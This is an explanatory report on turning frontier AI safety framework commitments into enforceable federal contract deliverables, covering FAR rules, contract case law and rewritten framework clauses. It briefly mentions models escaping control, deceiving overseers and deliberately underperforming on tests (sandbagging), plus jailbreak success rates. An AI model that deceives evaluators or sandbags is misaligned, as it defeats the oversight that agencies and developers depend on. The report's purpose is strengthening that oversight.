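# Writing frontier AI safety framework duties into federal contracts as deliverables that can be checked

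## Safety frameworks and how a federal buyer accepts or rejects work

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer of highly capable AI models sets out how it tests those models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Most began as voluntary policies, which the developer can revise, and a customer ordinarily has no contract claim if the developer ignores them. A federal agency could change this by making the framework's duties a condition of purchase. It could write its own list of deliverables, bind the developer to the framework as published, or accept a promise of effort backed by reports and government testing. Under any of these options, the agency's contracting officer, who is unlikely to be an AI specialist, will have to decide whether the developer did what it promised.

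### What a framework contains

Frameworks vary in length and vocabulary, but most have similar contents. The developer names the risks, typically help with biological or chemical weapons, serious cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. For each risk it sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it would consider the model dangerous without further protection. A common threshold is the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The developer then lists safeguards to lower the risk, such as filters against misuse or protection against theft of the model. A final part on governance covers who runs the tests, who decides on release, and what the company publishes.

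The thresholds and safeguards together form what people in the field call an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition, the trigger, is met. Something close to this happened in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. All three then reported adopting stronger protections, including tighter security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring, without a positive finding of danger. That caution is sensible, but a contract drafter should note that "could not rule out" depends heavily on judgment. Two competent testers could look at the same results and disagree about whether the condition had been met.

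At least 12 companies had a framework by November 2025, by the same count, and the number had more than doubled that year. The next edition of the report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), states that 12 companies published or updated a framework during 2025. It also describes most risk management as still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions, including California, are starting to turn some practices into law. California's 2025 statute requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework, but the developers still write most of its content.

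### The rulebook in December 2026

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs how executive agencies buy things. President Trump ordered a rewrite in April 2025. The FAR Council, the officials who issue the regulation, posted new model text part by part before formal rulemaking, and agencies adopted it through "class deviations", which are standing permissions to depart from the codified regulation. Virtually all federal agencies have now done so, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, by the law firm Wiley (2026). Defense contracting officers have been using the rewritten Part 1 since 1 February 2026 under a DoD memorandum, and a GSA memorandum adopts the rewritten Part 46 for the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of much of the government.

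Formal rules are following in three releases. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, announced the first set of proposed rules in June 2026. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within government, listed the parts covered and a comment deadline of 23 July. The FAR Council published the second release on 18 September, with comments due on 19 October. This brought the total to eight of 12 planned rulemakings, and Wiley noted that the Council had given no date for final rules. The third release does not appear to have been published by early December. The parts most relevant to a safety duty stand as follows.

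| FAR part | What it governs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who may act for the government | Model text in use; proposed rule, June 2026 |
| 12 and 15 | Commercial purchases; negotiated purchases | Model text in use; proposed rule, September 2026 |
| 33 and 49 | Disputes; termination | Model text in use; proposed rule, June 2026 |
| 32, 42 and 46 | Payment; contract administration; inspection and acceptance | Model text in use; no proposed rule in either release |

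The new rules on inspection and acceptance, which determine whether a government buyer can reject a late or empty safety report, exist only as model text. An officer who drafts a safety duty now should expect the wording around it to change. The new Part 1 limits the disruption because, unless a rule provides otherwise, a change to the FAR applies to solicitations issued on or after its effective date. A contracting officer may add the change to an existing contract, but with "appropriate consideration", which in practice means giving the contractor something in return.

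### Who acts, from solicitation to payment

Only a contracting officer may sign, administer or terminate a contract on the government's behalf. This rule appears in the Department of Energy's *Part 1* (2025), a copy of the model text. Contracting officers have "wide latitude to exercise business judgment" and are responsible for making sure the contractor complies with the terms. They are also supposed to seek advice from specialists in fields such as engineering, law and information security, so they are not expected to understand a biosecurity evaluation unaided.

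The specialist closest to the work is usually the contracting officer's representative, normally a government employee, whom the officer appoints in writing to help monitor the contract's technical side. The officer must appoint one for most contracts and may do so for firm fixed-price contracts, where the price does not change with the contractor's costs. The representative cannot change the price, quality, quantity, delivery or any other term, and cannot direct the contractor to act against the contract. If a representative with a machine-learning background concludes halfway through that the agreed test is obsolete, they can recommend a better one, but only the contracting officer can make the developer run it, and only through the contract's own terms or a change to them.

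A purchase starts with a solicitation, in which the agency describes what it wants, on what terms, and how it will compare offers. Adding a safety duty costs least at this stage, because every bidder prices the same text. The office that needs the product, often called the program office, supplies the technical requirements. For a service, it also supplies a quality assurance surveillance plan, which should state what work the government will monitor and how. After the agency compares offers, the contracting officer checks that the proposed contract meets all legal requirements and that money is available, then awards the contract by signing it, and performance begins.

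The inspection rules are awkward for anyone who wants the government to check safety work itself. Access to a model that the developer also sells to the public would ordinarily count as a commercial service. For such services, the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul* text of Part 46 requires the government to rely on the contractor for all inspection and testing before the contractor submits the work. For a safety framework, this means that by default the developer first tests its own model and reports the results. The government keeps a right to inspect, and no contract may take that right away.

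Higher-stakes purchases can be an exception to this, at least under the older codified text of Part 12, which the overhaul is replacing. In CustomsMobile's copy of that text, a contracting officer who buys commercial items for critical applications must put alternative inspection procedures in an addendum to the contract. An agency could use such an addendum to have government testers examine a model, as long as it planned for this before award.

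Acceptance is the legal act at the end of inspection. For a service, an authorized official approves specific work as partial or complete performance, which acknowledges that the work meets the contract's requirements. The contracting officer is responsible for acceptance but can assign that responsibility to a contract administration office or another agency. The officer should ordinarily reject work that falls short in any respect, and normally gives the contractor a chance to fix it within the delivery schedule at no extra cost to the government.

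The officer may also accept work with a serious defect if economy or urgency favors it, but needs technical advice that the work is safe to use, the agreement of the office that set the requirements, and a price reduction or something else of value in exchange. Under "conditional acceptance", the contractor must complete the work by a set date, and the officer generally withholds enough money to finish it.

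The government must give reasons when it rejects work, and it must send the notice promptly because the law may treat silence as acceptance. A contracting officer who receives a 200-page evaluation report and sends it to another agency for a three-month review could lose the right to reject it before the reviewers finish. Drafters can prevent this by writing a review period into the contract.

The government pays after it accepts the work and receives a proper invoice. Acceptance weakens its position. Under the codified clause for commercial purchases, which the contracting site SamSearch reproduces and explains, the buyer keeps some rights after acceptance but must use them promptly and before the item materially changes, unless the defect itself caused the change. This rule is reasonable for a desk but harder to apply to a hosted AI model, which the developer may replace with a new version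 a few months after acceptance. The government has remedies, up to termination, when a contractor has plainly broken a duty, but whether the officer can identify the failure is a separate question.

### What the government requires of AI vendors now

No government-wide acquisition rule appears to require an AI vendor to have a safety framework, or to follow one it has published. Federal policy has come close to such a requirement in several ways in 2026.

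Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, made the most direct proposal. In a letter to President Trump on 11 May, its president, Brad Carson, asked the administration to make federal contracts conditional on the developer having completed a government-designed evaluation before deployment and received "a greenlight for release". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests advanced models, would develop the evaluation methods with its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The requirement would apply to companies rather than particular models, covering any developer that had spent $100 million or more on computing for frontier training in the past 12 months, and frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue. Carson wanted the review to cover cyberattack and chemical, biological,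 radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and suggested several further risks, including models that deceive their overseers.

Under Carson's proposal, the contracting officer would only have to check for the greenlight, and CAISI would make the hard technical judgment. The proposal would do less about conduct after award, since a developer could pass in March and neglect its safeguards in June without failing anything the officer had to check. The letter partly addresses this by also asking for incident reporting. Its reasoning is that someone had already gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and that a review before release does not stop that kind of event. When Reuters covered the letter in Godoy's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, CAISI was already reviewing some models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft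 and xAI. Carson's proposal would instead require companies to pass a review before selling to the government.

The administration then chose a voluntary system in its June 2026 executive order, which *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes in detail. Officials must design a classified benchmarking process for identifying "covered frontier models", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A developer may volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

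Tillipman, a scholar of government contracts law, argues that the disclaimer matters less than it seems, because agencies can make participation a condition of purchase without new legislation. They could make it a pass/fail minimum for bidders, or give participating bidders a better technical rating. The second approach is often more powerful at first, since companies change their behavior before anyone announces a mandate. Her main precedents are FedRAMP, the security authorization program for cloud services, and CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity scheme for its contractors. Both grew out of executive-branch policy and became conditions of sale.

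The precedents are good evidence that procurement can make a voluntary program binding in practice, but weaker evidence that this program will give a contracting officer something to check. FedRAMP had a public baseline, whereas the threshold for a covered model is secret. And as Tillipman stresses, the designation is a risk label. It marks a model as capable enough to need special handling, but doesn't certify that the developer has handled it well. An officer who learned that a model was "covered" would know that safeguards mattered more, but not whether the developer had put them in place. The framework was due by 1 August, but in early November The Information reported, in "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework", that the administration was still declining to release details.

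Agencies can put AI policy into contracts quickly. After a 2025 executive order on ideological bias in AI, the White House budget office issued guidance, and the Department of Energy turned it into a contract clause. Tillipman reports that the department treats compliance as "material" to eligibility for award and payment, warns that noncompliance may end the contract, and extends the clause to subcontractors at every tier. Ideological bias has little to do with severe risk, but agencies could add a safety duty to contracts the same way.

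In section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress directed the Defense Department to develop cybersecurity and physical security requirements for the AI it acquires, with the aim of imposing them on vendors through defense contracting rules. The requirements are meant to address theft, tampering and compromised supply chains. They overlap with the part of a typical safety framework that covers protecting the model itself, but they leave out testing models for dangerous capabilities and what a developer must do about the results.

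A contracting officer could put a safety duty into a single contract now, without waiting for any of this. The new Part 1 lets officials use a practice that the FAR does not address, if it serves the government's interest and no law, executive order or regulation forbids it. Part 1 also tells officials to favor commercial products over "Government-unique solutions", so a vendor could argue that a long list of custom safety deliverables conflicts with that policy, but the argument would not bar the agency from requiring them.

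### What a duty must state

A framework might say that the developer will assess its models for severe risks and apply appropriate safeguards. If an agency copies that sentence into a contract, the contracting officer will have to decide a year later whether the developer performed, with no missed deadline to point to and no required document to inspect. If the officer doubts the safeguards, the developer can reply that it considered them appropriate, and the contract contains no text the officer can cite in response. The officer may be right that the work was poor and still be unable to write the reasons that a rejection notice needs.

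Grading the failure makes the officer's problem worse. Under *FAR Overhaul*, a defect is "critical" if it is likely to create hazardous conditions or prevent a vital agency mission, "major" if it is likely to make the product fail or materially less usable, and "minor" if it has little bearing on use. These grades suit a faulty valve, but a chatbot whose developer skipped a biosecurity test will still answer the agency's questions, so an official who looked only at usability might call the missing test minor. A contract administration office can often accept minor defects without going back to the contracting officer. If the agency regards a skipped test as critical, the contract should specify that.

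Part 46 describes complex items as having qualities "not wholly visible in the end item", which the buyer has to establish progressively, through tests and controls during the work. Safety testing of an AI model fits this description closely. By the time the agency starts using the model, the evidence of whether the developer tested it properly is in the developer's records, and the agency will see those records only if the contract requires someone to produce them.

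The contract must also bind the right company. Many agencies get AI through a cloud platform, a reseller or a consulting firm, so the developer may never sign a government contract. Government inspection at a subcontractor does not create a contract between the government and the subcontractor. A duty that begins "the developer shall" has little force if only a reseller signed the contract, unless the reseller has to obtain the same promise from the developer.

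Part 1 bars the FAR from requiring a vendor to certify that it follows its own framework unless the procurement statutes allow such a certification. Even a lawful certification would give the officer only the vendor's own assessment of its compliance.

A compliance check is easy to confuse with an adequacy judgment. A compliance check determines whether the developer did what the contract requires, such as running the named test on the named model and delivering the results by the due date. A contracting officer with no background in AI can usually make that finding with some help from the technical representative. An adequacy judgment determines whether the required test and safeguards are enough to keep the risk acceptable, which takes specialists, who disagree. A drafter can settle some of that judgment before award by having experts choose the test and the passing result, so that the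 officer only has to compare the reported result with the passing one. Where the experts cannot agree on a number, the drafter has to decide what the officer will receive on the due date and which words in the contract would justify rejecting it.

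## The case for writing each safety duty as a checkable deliverable

An agency can enforce a safety duty only if it can show that the developer did not perform it. When a developer does poor safety work but nothing goes wrong that year, the agency has no visible loss, so the only sign of failure is work that the developer owed and never did. The contracting officer must identify that missing work to reject a delivery, withhold money or end the contract. The officer can easily show that a named report due by 1 March did not arrive, but needs an expert to show that safeguards were not "appropriate", and the developer will bring its own expert to dispute the claim.

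Vague safety terms can put the more careful bidder at a disadvantage, because a developer that plans to do less safety work benefits from the loose wording and can also bid lower. Developers that intend to do the work lose little by agreeing to deliver a document by a set date. This argument doesn't assume that developers act in bad faith.

### What makes a promise enforceable

The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* summarizes American contract law, and courts often follow it, although it does not bind them. Under section 33, reprinted in Davis's *Contracts in United States Common Law*, a term is certain enough if a court can use it to tell whether someone broke the contract and to choose a suitable remedy. Leaving terms open may show that the parties did not intend to make a binding deal.

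The Federal Circuit applied this test to a government contract in *Ace-Federal Reporters, Inc. v. Barram* (2000). The General Services Administration had hired ten companies to transcribe hearings, and agencies had to use them unless they obtained a waiver. Some agencies bought transcripts elsewhere without one, and six of the companies sought lost profits. The government argued that the exceptions left its promise worthless. The court disagreed because agencies could go outside the list only with a waiver, so each purchase without one was a breach. The two sides had also agreed on the exact number of pages the agencies had bought elsewhere, which gave the court a basis for calculating damages. The case suggests that a duty can have exceptions and stay enforceable if an outsider can tell whether an exception applied.

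A promise that leaves everything to the promisor's choice can fail to create a contract at all. In the Federal Circuit's *Ridge Runner Forestry v. Veneman* (2002), a fire protection company had signed agreements with the Forest Service in four successive years. It claimed $180,000, alleging that the government had systematically shut it out of the work. The government had promised only to consider using the company, and the company had to supply equipment only if it was "willing and able". The court called these illusory promises, "words in promissory form that promise nothing", and found that no contract had ever existed.

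An AI purchase would be unlikely to collapse in this way, since the agency pays a price and the developer supplies a model, and that exchange is enough for a contract. But a safety clause inside a valid contract can still be empty. A developer that "may consider" pausing a release has the same freedom it would have had without the clause. (A promise of "reasonable efforts" is different, because courts do give it some content.)

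### Who bears the risk of unclear words

When a term has more than one reasonable meaning, courts usually read it against the party that wrote it, a rule called *contra proferentem*. That party is the government if the agency drafts the safety duty.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Seckinger* (1970) shows how unclear contract wording can cost the government money. A plumbing contractor's employee was injured by an electric wire while working at a Marine base, and won $45,000 from the government for its negligence. The government then tried to recover the money from the contractor under a standard clause that made the contractor responsible for all damage resulting from its "fault or negligence". The Court read the clause against the United States because the government had drafted it. If the government wanted contractors to pay for the government's own negligence, that intention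 had to "appear with clarity from the face of the contract". The Court still allowed the government to recover whatever share of the loss it could prove the contractor's negligence had caused.

The government had required the *Seckinger* clause in fixed-price construction contracts since at least 1938, yet the Solicitor General told the Court that 200 government suits over the same or similar wording were pending. Drafters therefore have reason to doubt that a loose safety term will acquire a settled meaning through use.

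Two clauses that are clear on their own can also become ambiguous in the same contract. In *Instruments for Industry Inc v. United States* (1974), the Second Circuit considered a contract whose inspection clause, read alone, gave acceptance an effect that the guaranty clause did not plainly remove. The court held that the two clauses together were ambiguous and read them against the government. The same could happen to an agency that adds a safety schedule to a contract with a standard inspection clause but doesn't state which rights continue after it accepts a safety report.

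The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ambiguities*, an archived guide for government litigators, describes limits to the rule. If the ambiguity is hidden, the contractor wins only if its reading is reasonable and it relied on that reading. If the ambiguity is glaring, the contractor has a duty to ask about it before bidding, and if it does not, it cannot rely on its preferred reading later.

Suppose a contract requires a biosecurity test "before each release". The developer tests the original model, then replaces it four months later with an updated version that it regards as maintenance. The agency thinks the update was a release. Both readings are reasonable, and a bidder might not have noticed the ambiguity, so the developer would have a good chance of winning the dispute. A sentence defining "release" would have prevented it. A requirement for "appropriate safeguards" is obviously vague,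 so the developer might not get the benefit of the rule, but the officer would still have to find a meaning definite enough to show a breach.

All this supports exact wording more than long wording, because each extra deliverable gives the government another chance to make a drafting mistake and pay for it.

### What developers have written so far

A drafter could save work by copying duties from the frameworks that developers have already published, if those texts are definite enough. The most detailed evidence on this is in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), for which researchers from the risk-management group SaferAI assessed the frameworks of 12 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

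The researchers used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs the process. The researchers scored each company on each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving 780 scores in all, and supported each score with quotations and reasons. Firm commitments scored higher than discretionary ones.

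Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The researchers also combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion, and this composite framework scored 54%. A contract drafter could therefore assemble stronger text than any single company's framework by collecting the best parts of existing ones.

Governance had the widest gap between the median (20%) and the composite (75%). For risk analysis, which includes setting measurable thresholds, the median was 17% and the composite 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices exist but companies have not adopted them, while good methods of risk analysis may not exist yet. If they are right, an agency can borrow wording for responsible officials, reports and audits now, but will find much less to borrow for measurement.

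The findings on discretion matter most for a contract. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. Companies often promised to develop protections later without specifying them, and executives typically had final authority. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". No company scored above 10% for measurable limits on its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

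Some wording became looser during the study. In February 2025 xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August its text read "we may notify". Google DeepMind replaced the three internal councils named in one version of its framework with an "appropriate governance function" in the next. It also dropped the "2x" from its example of how much a model would have to accelerate AI research to count as dangerous. Companies may have good reasons for such changes, but neither company explained them clearly, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or lowered their standards.

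Few companies named a risk owner, the person answerable for a given risk, so an official with a question about a missing test would often not know whom to call. Only Microsoft, which scored 75%, explicitly assigned risk ownership to designated senior executives. NVIDIA and Anthropic scored 50% for describing relevant roles without fully settling who owned which risk. Anthropic was the only company to describe a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less.

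These scores measure companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company with careful internal practices would score badly if its public document were thin, and one that ignored its own promises would score well if it had made enough of them. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the usual published summary of test results, despite having committed to share them. Under the criteria, companies also earn credit for stating a threshold, even one set too high to catch anything dangerous.

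Scoring also involves judgment. At least two additional researchers reviewed every score, but the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not sharp. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. The scoring deliberately penalized discretionary language, so the low totals partly reflect the researchers' view of what a framework is for. The quoted phrases are better evidence for a contract drafter than the percentages, since anyone can see that "we may notify" requires nothing.

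The frameworks have also changed since the researchers scored them, when Anthropic's was at version 2.2. METR's *Published company policies*, an index kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists version 3.0 in February 2026 and three more versions by May. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, with sections on regular risk reports and external review. According to Anthropic, version 3.2 gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside its board, the power to request an outside review of those reports.

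OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is still the foundation of the company's approach, but in May OpenAI (2026) added a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to cover its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The new document has a section on who is responsible for managing risk. A fresh assessment might well change both companies' scores.

### The parts of a checkable duty

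A duty that a contracting officer can check has seven parts: who acts, what triggers the action, what the action is, when it is due, what evidence it leaves, what test applies, and what consequence follows. All seven can fit into a short clause, such as the illustrative one below.

> If a test listed in Attachment A gives a result above the limit stated there, the contractor's Model Safety Officer shall deliver a signed report to the contracting officer within 10 calendar days of the result. The report shall list the safeguards then in operation and include the complete test log. The government will accept the report if it contains every item in Attachment B. The government may withhold that month's fee until it accepts the report.

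The company owes this duty no matter who signs the report. Naming an officer gives the government a person to call and makes it harder for the company to claim later that each department thought another was responsible.

The trigger starts the duty, and for a routine report it can be a date. The action needs a verb whose completion leaves evidence, such as "deliver", "run", "notify" or "suspend". "Ensure", "address" and "manage" are poor choices because two people can watch the same conduct and disagree about whether the action happened. A deadline needs a starting point as well as a length. "Within 10 days" is of little use if the parties can dispute whether the period began when the test finished or when an executive read the result.

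The example requires the complete test log as evidence, so the government's technical representative can confirm that the developer ran the test on the right model. The acceptance criterion limits what the contracting officer has to decide, because Attachment B is a checklist and the officer can cite a missing item as the reason in a rejection notice.

If the contract states no consequence, the officer must rely on the government's general remedies and may have to argue about how serious the defect is. Withholding a month's fee is a modest penalty for a large developer, but the officer can apply it without proving that the missing report endangered anyone.

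Developers have already written some of these parts themselves. According to Stelling and colleagues, Microsoft committed to re-evaluating its models at least every six months. Naver specified a test every three months, or whenever performance rose sixfold. Amazon listed the executives who must receive a report when a model crosses a critical threshold. A contracting officer could check any of these with the right records. The developers did not include a duty to give those records to a customer, which is understandable in a policy a company writes for itself.

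### Six framework phrases, rewritten

The phrases below come from the 2025 frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues quote them. Nearby text may supply some of the missing parts, and later versions may differ. The rewrites and their time limits are illustrative, and an agency would need specialist advice before using any of them.

None of the phrases includes an acceptance criterion or a consequence for failing to meet it. To keep the table short, every rewrite relies on one shared clause, which is also illustrative: "The government will accept a document required by this schedule if it contains every item on the matching checklist in Attachment B. Until the government accepts the document, it may withhold that month's fee."

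| Phrase and company | Missing parts, besides test and consequence | Illustrative rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| "we may notify" law enforcement (xAI) | Firm action, responsible person, deadline, evidence | "Within 24 hours of confirming an event listed in Attachment C, the contractor's Model Safety Officer shall notify the agency named there and send the contracting officer a copy of the notice." |
| Safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" (Google DeepMind) | Firm action, responsible person, definite trigger, deadline | "The contractor's Model Safety Officer shall deliver an updated safety case every six months, and within 30 days of confirming an event listed in Attachment C. Each update shall mark every change." |
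| "appropriate governance function" (Google DeepMind) | Identity of the decision-maker, evidence | "At least five business days before each release to the government, the council named in Attachment D shall approve or refuse the release, and its chair shall deliver the signed decision within two business days." |
| External expert advice on safeguards "as deemed appropriate" (G42) | Firm action, trigger, deadline, evidence | "At least 15 days before each release to the government, the contractor's Model Safety Officer shall deliver a safeguards review by an assessor listed in Attachment E, in the form in which the assessor signed it." |
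| "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" (Anthropic) | Responsible person, exact action, deadline, evidence | "Within 48 hours of finding that a safeguard listed in Attachment A has failed, the contractor's Model Safety Officer shall restore it or suspend the government's access to the model, and shall deliver a dated log of each step." |
| "implemented appropriate information security standards" (xAI) | Responsible person, named standard, deadline, evidence | "Within 30 days of award, and each year after that, the contractor's head of security shall deliver an independent auditor's report on whether the systems storing the model meet the standard named in Attachment F." |

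A safety case (second row) is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is acceptably safe for a particular use. The deliverable in the fourth row is the assessor's signed version because none of the 12 companies had promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

The rewrites change what the developer must do. Anthropic's phrase could cover any risk that arises while better protection is on the way, but the rewrite covers only the safeguards in Attachment A. If the drafters leave an important safeguard off that list, the developer can let it fail without breaching this clause. The security row requires only an auditor's report, so a complete report that describes a serious weakness would satisfy the clause. An agency that wants the developer to fix the weakness has to add that duty to the contract.

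Developers can also object, with good reason, that safety methods change too quickly for fixed text. A contract that locks in a test for three years could oblige a developer to keep running it long after it has stopped being useful. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally from version 3.0 of its framework and published extensive reasons for doing so. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility may suit a document meant for internal learning.

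The waiver in *Ace-Federal* suggests a way to keep some of that flexibility. The contract could let the developer replace a listed test if it delivers its reasons and the proposed substitute in advance and the contracting officer agrees in writing. The officer would need technical advice, and a slow answer could delay a better test. To reduce the delay, the contract could let the developer add tests or protections at any time and require written agreement only before the developer removes one.

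## How to write a trigger and its pre-stated response

Some protections make sense only for a model that turns out to be dangerous. In an if-then commitment, the agency and the developer agree beforehand which test result matters and what the developer must do if it occurs. The agency then avoids paying for protections on every model when it may never need them. It also avoids having to negotiate after an alarming result with a developer that already has the contract.

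### Tripwires and limit evals

METR began developing the idea in 2023 with Holden Karnofsky, who explained it the next year in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Karnofsky starts with a "tripwire capability", something a model can do that would make it dangerous without extra protection. The developer promises to have certain safeguards in place for any model with that capability, and to delay deployment or development if they are not ready.

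Karnofsky's main example is a model that can advise a malicious person on making a chemical or biological weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model has the tripwire capability if its advice gives that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may keep it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it.

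People who disagree about how soon such models will arrive can still agree on this promise. A competing bidder that thinks the capability is far off should price the duty at little more than the cost of testing.

Developers cannot run the most direct test, which would be to have amateurs build a real weapon with the model's help. They use easier tests instead, such as questions about biology, and reason that a model that fails those could not manage the real task. That reasoning no longer applies once a model passes. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that someone could in principle run within about a year. In one, the model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless, but there would be no practical way to find out. Karnofsky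 argues that the developer should then assume the capability may well be present and act accordingly. A contract can state that presumption, so that the contracting officer does not have to prove that the model is dangerous.

Karnofsky would also reserve if-then commitments for safeguards that are costly or slow to build, since a developer can adopt a cheap one without waiting for a trigger. In a contract, a basic misuse filter should be an ordinary duty from the first day, while an expensive change to how the developer stores the model could be required only after a trigger is met.

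Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer warned in 2024 that many then-current tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after another year or two, and that it was probably too early for policymakers to prescribe specific commitments.

### Pairing a risk limit with a safeguard limit

A clause with an exact trigger can still end in a vague promise to "apply stronger safeguards". *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) borrows a solution from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It pairs a key risk indicator, which measures how dangerous a model might be, with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own threshold. If it cannot, the developer pauses development until it can.

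In one fictional example, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1%. That limit on the chance of damage is the risk tolerance, the amount of risk that someone has decided to accept. Any two of the test score, the security level and the risk tolerance determine the third. An agency that raises the score that triggers the requirement without asking for better security is therefore accepting more risk, even if no one writes that down.

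Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking a test score to a probability of damage remains difficult, and suggest asking panels of experts to estimate the steps in between. The numbers in a first contract will therefore be educated guesses. Pairing the two limits is still useful to a contracting officer, who needs only those limits and the two results. The experts who set the limits before award must justify the risk tolerance.

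For misuse, the control indicator could be the share of jailbreak attempts (requests phrased to get a model to break its own rules) that succeed in a test. It could also be the number of jailbroken exchanges per month in actual use, but the developer can count only the ones it detects, so poor monitoring would make the number look better.

### Choices in writing the trigger

A trigger needs to name a test, its version and the exact result that activates the trigger. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed wrote thresholds in terms such as "meaningful uplift", without specifying how much uplift was meaningful.

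Adding a number to a trigger does not always make it checkable. One of Anthropic's thresholds for AI that automates research depends on "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities. The company itself estimates what the rate would otherwise have been, and must also find it plausible that automation caused much of the doubling. A contracting officer therefore could not check such a trigger by comparing two figures. Anthropic revised the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, noting that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

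A framework's definitions may also change after the contract is awarded. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A drafter who uses one of that framework's capability levels should copy the definition and its date into the contract, because the label's meaning could change.

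The contract must also identify the model and its tools. A model may do better with a web browser, more time to reason, or room for longer documents. Campos and colleagues point out that a model that accepts long enough inputs can pick up dangerous knowledge from what a user gives it, even if it learned none in training. The developer should therefore test the exact version it supplies, in the strongest setup the agency's users can access.

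A trigger needs a separate rule for refusals, because a model trained to refuse hacking requests may fail a hacking test even though it has the skill. Anyone who stole the model could remove that training, so if the agency is worried about theft, the developer should test a version without it.

Testers can also get a low score from a model by not trying very hard. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and Campos and colleagues want it to match the effort a real attacker might make. Published practice varies widely. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for describing its elicitation methods and gave five companies zero.

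Anthropic's first policy gave a figure for elicitation, 1% of compute, but the company dropped it in October 2024 because specific methods can become outdated. An agency could instead set minimums for each test, such as the number of attempts per task, the computing budget and the days specialists spend improving prompts and tools. The test log would show whether the developer met those minimums, but not whether the specialists were skilled or whether the model deliberately underperformed, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging among the risks for which the company was still developing tests.

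Campos and colleagues recommend testing both at fixed intervals and after a set increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with gains in efficiency. Anthropic originally ran its full assessment every three months. In 2024 it switched to testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements, because the three-month schedule had led teams to favor frequent tests over better ones.

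A contracting officer has no independent way to measure effective compute, so a contract could require a test every six months and before any new model version or tool reaches the agency. The agency can check the date and see for itself when a new version or tool arrives.

The safety margin is the gap between the level that experts consider dangerous and the test result that triggers the duty. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests such a buffer so that the duty begins when tests show the capability is fairly near, before it is clearly present. Anthropic once required a sixfold buffer but dropped it, saying the science could not support a precise figure. Any margin in a contract will therefore be a judgment, and drafters should put only the resulting trigger in the clause. If experts see danger at 30% and the contract sets the trigger at 20%, a developer whose model scores 22% should not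 be able to argue that the duty starts at 30%.

Some test results will be unclear, so the contract has to state whether an unclear result triggers the response. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes such a case from August 2026. Early test results for OpenAI's model Astra were strong enough that the company could not rule out "Critical", its highest level of hacking ability. It tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. Twenty-five days later, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that further tests had led OpenAI to conclude that Astra did meet the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for certainty before acting, Astra would have spent those weeks under weaker controls.

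*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar rule, with a deadline, for OpenAI's monitoring of training. When a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they should pause the activity. A contract can use the same structure with a longer deadline, so that the duty applies unless the developer shows by a set date that the result was below the limit.

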